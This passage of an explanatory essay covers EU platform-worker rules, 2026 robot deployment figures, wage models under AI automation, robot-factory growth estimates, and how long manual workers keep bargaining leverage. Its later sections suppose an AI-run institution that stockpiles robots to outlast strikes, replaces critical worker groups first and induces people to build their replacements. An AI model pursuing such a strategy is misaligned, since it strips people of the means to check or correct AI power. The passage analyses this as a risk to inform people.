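- A worker can ask for a review and must get a proper written answer within two weeks.
- Workers can have their data, including ratings, sent to someone else, which would make a tool like FairFare easier to run.
- Their representatives can ask for average hours and earnings.

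It also presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the company directs and controls them. The company can try to prove otherwise.

These rights would help riders notice a shared problem, but they do not entitle a rider to see what the app offers everyone else. The rule about human decisions could also become a formality. People at Andon Labs reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee, but they had also prompted that recommendation. A reviewer with hundreds of cases a day might approve nearly all of them. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring reviewers to have training and the authority to overrule the software, and by protecting them from punishment for overruling it.

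Most riders cannot yet rely on these rules. Governments had until December 2, 2026 to write them into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) on the Hungarian news site 444. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering part of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reported in EUobserver that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour laws.

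On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times (2026). The Commission can sue governments that miss the deadline, and the court may fine them, but this usually takes years. Until a government adopts the rules, the directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so riders have to use other laws. Those laws can have some force, as when Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for removing drivers through automated systems.

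Subcontracting may cause problems for riders even after governments act. In German food delivery, riders often work for a smaller firm that supplies labour to the app company. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on this arrangement, which would make the app companies employ riders directly. The directive requires equal protection for riders hired through such firms, but a rider with a complaint may still have to work out which company can resolve it.

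## How long physical work would stay human

Riders, dockworkers and soldiers have leverage only while somebody needs them to ride, lift or fight. How long they keep it once AI does most cognitive work depends on when robots can do physical jobs and how quickly factories can build those robots. In 2026 robots were well behind AI for cognitive work. Binder notes that AI systems were producing original mathematical proofs and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Most of that year's new humanoid robots went to entertainers, laboratories and companies collecting training data.

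### Robots at work in late 2026

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 8 per cent a year. In November IFR (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees. Even South Korea, which has the highest density, has more than nine employees for each robot.

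Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which draws on another of the federation's releases. Nearly half of them moved goods, and many of the rest guided visitors or cleaned floors. These figures cover only 238 suppliers, so actual sales were probably higher.

Humanoids get more attention because they could in principle use stairs, tools and vehicles made for people. Estimates of how many are sold or shipped vary widely. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for commercial use in 2025, while *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, put all humanoid shipments that year above 18,000. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*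 (2026) puts the world total at just over 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure almost twice as high for China alone. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts as a humanoid, since some models are child-sized and others run on wheels.

More than 60 per cent of the robots in Counterpoint's total went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehousing 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. Some of these work on production lines for electronics and car parts, and others are on trial. Counterpoint's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, but the Taiwanese technology site DIGITIMES (2026) reports that shops, theme parks and other public places accounted for most of the growth.

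Driverless taxis do far more paid work. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was open to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its cars completed 1.5 million rides in California that month, but they now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, estimates the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars.

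Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. The American company Aurora started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in May 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. It has since added routes, but about two million people in the United States still drive heavy trucks for a living.

Construction robots are increasingly moving from pilot projects into everyday use, according to idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), a release from the German institute that helps write the federation's yearbook. Repair is harder to automate because faults differ and have to be found first. Robots themselves need a lot of repair. A researcher who spent a year in a robotics laboratory reports in Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* that repairing its humanoid robot often took several people between a few days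 and two weeks. When a four-legged robot lost contact with its control system, two engineers laughed and said there were "thirty possibilities".

### Demonstrations and tests

The same researcher watched a speaker at a conference ask a humanoid for a hug. The robot hugged the speaker, but an operator hidden from the audience controlled every movement through a headset. In the laboratory, a humanoid took months to learn to open a bottle, and the success appeared for one second in a promotional video. Waymo's cars do drive themselves, but the company's safety officer told the US Senate that remote workers in the Philippines help when a car can't resolve a situation.

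Public contests are harder to stage-manage, though they test only part of what a worker does. At Beijing's humanoid half marathon in April 2026, some robots ran faster than people and 38 per cent of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, according to IDC. But running doesn't test how well a robot can use its hands. In 2025, Stanford researchers organised a contest in which software had to control a simulated robot through 50 household jobs. The winner earned 26 per cent of the available marks. Newer systems have probably improved on that, but in late 2026 employers still had no robot they could send to an unfamiliar building to fix whatever had broken.

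### Pay when AI does only the thinking

Suppose AI takes over cognitive work while robots stay as they are. Let C be the amount of cognitive work in the economy and P the amount of physical work. If it is hard to substitute one for the other, output might follow

output = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

Both amounts start at 1, so output does too. Employers pay for each unit of work what one more unit would add to output, and at first each kind of work earns half of all income. AI then raises C to 100. Output only about doubles, because a builder with perfect plans still needs bricklayers. Physical work now earns about 99 per cent of income, and its wage is nearly four times as high as before.

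If substitution is easier, output might instead follow

output = (0.5√C + 0.5√P)²

With C at 100, output rises about thirtyfold and the share going to physical work falls to 9 per cent. The physical wage still rises, and by more than in the other case:

| | Before AI | After, hard to substitute | After, easy to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Physical work's share of income | 50% | 99% | 9% |
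| Physical wage (before AI = 1) | 1 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Output lost if all physical work stops | 100% (hard) or 75% (easy) | 100% | 17% |

The bottom row is a rough measure of leverage. Where substitution is easy, people who work with their hands earn five and a half times as much as before, but a complete stoppage would now reduce output by 17 per cent, compared with 75 per cent before. Nobody could tell from their rising wage that they had lost most of their leverage. This is relative disempowerment, which can happen without robots.

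Past automation mostly resembles the hard-to-substitute case. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that income goes to the work machines do badly. Farming once employed at least 80 per cent of American workers and now employs less than 2 per cent, yet labour still receives about two thirds of national income. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm and $4 as a bag of chips, because people still have to drive trucks, stock shelves and build shops. The essay also argues that workers gain much less if jobs disappear faster than people can move to new ones, or if a machine is only slightly better than they are, since prices then hardly fall.

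Human workers usually become easier to replace with time. A firm that can't do without its drivers this month may be able to redesign its products or move its warehouses over five years, especially with cheap AI engineers to plan the change. The economy could therefore start close to the case where substitution is hard and move towards the one where it is easy.

The model omits capital, meaning land, buildings and machines. If the stock of capital were fixed and its owners received a third of all income, the wage in the hard case would rise about threefold instead of fourfold. If former office workers also doubled the manual workforce, the wage would rise only about 2.4-fold, because more people would be sharing the same trucks and tools.

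Well-paid workers can also lack political power. Many foreign engineers and managers in the Gulf earn good salaries but have no vote. High pay can still help workers keep some leverage, because people with savings can strike for longer. In the hard case, a government would also have to raise most of its taxes from manual workers, which would give it a reason to bargain with them.

### When wages rise and then collapse

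The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built a fuller model in 2024 that includes capital and machines that gradually take over more complex tasks. In their main scenario for human-level AI, machines can do every task after 20 years, and in a faster one after five. Wages rise at first because machines make most things cheap while only people can do the remaining tasks. But the same number of workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Once there are more workers than those tasks need, some have to compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to what a machine would cost. This can happen before machines can do every job.

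Wages can keep rising in the model if human work has no upper limit of complexity and automation is slow enough. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham wanted to believe that there is no such limit, but took seriously an objection from the economist Phil Trammell that high wages give employers a reason to automate exactly the jobs that still pay well. Nottingham also quoted a scenario in which society keeps labour scarce by reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

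The objection is especially strong for physical work. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If cognitive automation raised the wage to $120, the payback period would fall to about ten days. Investors will therefore spend more on replacing physical workers as those workers become more valuable.

### From directed workers to robot factories

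Davidson and Hadshar expect cognitive work to be automatable first because companies already have records of how people do it, in documents and on screens, whereas data about physical tasks is expensive to collect. They expect AI to direct human workers until physical work can be automated, and estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

The evidence for that number is fairly weak. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. But top firms probably do well partly because they already have the best workers and equipment, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Office workers who switched to manual jobs would also need tools, and people don't always follow instructions from software,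 as Luna's employees showed. A gain of three or four times would still be very large, and seems easier to defend.

Davidson and Hadshar expect demand for physical work to keep growing after people reach the limit of how efficiently they can work. Robots would then gradually take over, leaving people the tasks where they have the largest advantage, until robots outperform the best manual workers at everything. At that stage, robots could build robot factories.

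The world's stock of robots last doubled in about six years. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if factories made only more factories and machines, they could reproduce themselves in about two years. They think it might take a year or less if AI systems managed everything. They add that robots get cheaper to make as production grows, so the stock would be growing twice as fast after it had doubled between one and five times. A last stage, in which microscopic machines double in days or weeks, is much more speculative.

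### Binder's estimate

Binder gets a similar answer from much more detailed data. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry holds. An economy with a single industry shows how such data can give a growth rate:

g = (1 − a)/b − d

Here a is the value of the materials and power that go into a dollar's worth of output, b is the value of the plant needed to produce a dollar's worth a year, and d is the share of the plant that wears out each year. With invented values of 0.50 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.08 for d, g is 0.69 a year, and an industry that puts everything left over into new plant doubles in one year. Binder did the calculation for 402 industries at once, using American tables for 2017 and a method that goes back to the mathematician John von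 Neumann, and found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year.

Today's economy grows far more slowly than a fully automated one would because a new factory is useless without people to staff it. Robots would remove that limit because the economy could manufacture its own workers. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half of its output. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result, since they are a small part of the total.

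Yearly doubling applies only once the robots exist, and at first there would be few. Binder also modelled the build-out and found that overall production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would compete for machine tools and construction workers, physical goods would become more expensive, and more people might work in factories than before. For a few years, the boom would depend on human workers more than the economy does now.

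### Materials, diffusion and control

Binder argues that limits on raw materials do little to undermine such estimates. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth very little. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would have to build solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and would take closer to two years than one to double.

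Another objection is that new technology spreads slowly. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or railways did, because companies can take them on much as they hire skilled staff. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when such AI arrives. That is a reasonable answer about whether the explosion happens, but a poor one about human workers' leverage, since those few years may be most of the time in which they could still act.

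Regulation could add more delay. Binder thinks no country could restrict robots for long while another gained wealth and military strength by allowing them. This is plausible for a single country, but nobody knows how long a group of large countries could keep an agreement to restrict them. Another weakness is that the tables describe an economy that imports many of its parts and gets building permits at the usual speed. A country trying to build robots quickly might wait longer for transformers and planning permission than for the robots.

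The most important assumption is about how well AI can control robots. Davidson and Hadshar's doubling times start when AI can move a robot as well as people move their own bodies. Binder argues that this ability will come with general intelligence, because doing every remote job already requires mastering spatial reasoning and real-time control. Factory arms have long been strong and precise enough, and operators have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, so what is missing is the intelligence to control the machines. AI systems can already fold laundry with simple grippers, which gives this argument some support. But an AI could do nearly all of a country's office work without being able to do every remote job. The state of robotics in 2026 suggests that good control of hands may arrive some years after good reasoning.

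### The last task in 20

A few physical tasks may resist automation for longer than the rest, but Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems. Suppose people spread their time evenly over 20 tasks and machines take over 19 of them. Everyone can then move to the last task and do 20 times as much of it. Output can therefore grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limits it, and Binder expects that someone will have automated the last task by then.

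The arithmetic is right if everyone can do the remaining task. If that task needs skilled electricians and only a tenth of the displaced workers can learn the trade, output can grow less than threefold. AI instruction would shorten the training, but learning to work safely around high-voltage cables would still take time.

If the last task really is essential, the people who do it can also stop everything. They might find it easier to organise than today's workers do, since they would all be doing the same job. But the spare labour that lets output grow would also supply replacements for strikers:

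| Output compared with today | Share of workers the last task needs | Spare workers for each one employed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 19 |
| 5 times | 25% | 3 |
| 10 times | 50% | 1 |
| 20 times | 100% | 0 |

When the robots are new, 19 people could take each striker's place. They might refuse out of solidarity, as power workers did for the British miners in 1972, but some would need the money. Replacements would run out only after output had grown nearly 20-fold, and by then the economy would have vast resources for automating the task. The last workers would therefore have the most leverage shortly before they lost it, unless the task needed rare skills, which would give them leverage from the start.

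How soon a strike hurts also depends on the task. If the workers who load food onto trucks strike, shopkeepers notice within days. If the workers who repair robots strike and 1 per cent of the robots break down each week, 90 per cent are still running after ten weeks and 77 per cent after half a year. An AI-run institution could hold out longer by building spare robots in advance, as the British government did by stockpiling coal.

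### How many years

Forecasts for humanoid robots give one rough estimate of how long it would take to replace human workers. IDC expects shipments of 510,000 in 2030, with sales nearly doubling every year until then, which implies a total of about a million shipped by the end of that year. If that total kept doubling every year, it would reach 100 million in about 2037 and a billion in 2040. Each robot might do the work of three people by running day and night, so 100 million could replace most of the manual workers in several large countries, provided they were as capable as people. Replacement could take longer, because few industries have doubled every year for so long and the robots would wear out.

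Binder projects a much faster build-out, on the assumption that AI can already do the work and that investors know it. Together, the two estimates suggest that people would keep substantial leverage through physical work for between three and 15 years after AI had taken over most cognitive work. The period would be closer to three years if AI became able to control robots at about the same time as it mastered other work, and closer to 15 if that ability came later, if permits and power supply delayed construction, or if large countries restricted robots.

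People could lose their leverage sooner where it matters most. An institution worried about strikes could start by replacing the few groups whose strikes could stop everything else, rather than all physical workers. These groups are often small. Only about 120,000 people install and repair power lines in the United States. Contracts like the American dockworkers', which restricts port automation until 2030, can delay replacement for one group at a time. Armies and police forces might also buy robots early, at prices no employer would pay, because a ruler who fears defection cares less about the cost.

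### Building the replacements

An AI-run institution could probably use the interval to get people to build the robots that would replace them. The work would look like any other construction boom. Electricians would wire a factory, drivers would deliver its machines and technicians would set them up, all for much higher wages than before. Each would gain by taking the job, and refusing it would change nothing because somebody else would take it. The miners who dug the coal stockpile in the early 1980s were in much the same position, even though they belonged to one of the strongest unions in Britain.

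Workers would have some advantages that the miners lacked. A robot factory is large, takes a year or more to build and has an obvious purpose, so people would have time to object. High wages would help workers pay for a strike. They could demand shares in the robots, a legal say over their use, or limits on police robots, instead of trying to stop all automation. Opponents of data centres have already delayed billions of dollars' worth of construction with much weaker means.

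But such a refusal would have to hold across borders, because if electricians in one country won't wire a factory, it can be built in another. It would also have to come early, when robots are still scarce and clumsy and the danger is easy to dismiss. If workers waited for proof that robots could do their jobs, robots could by then replace those who refused.
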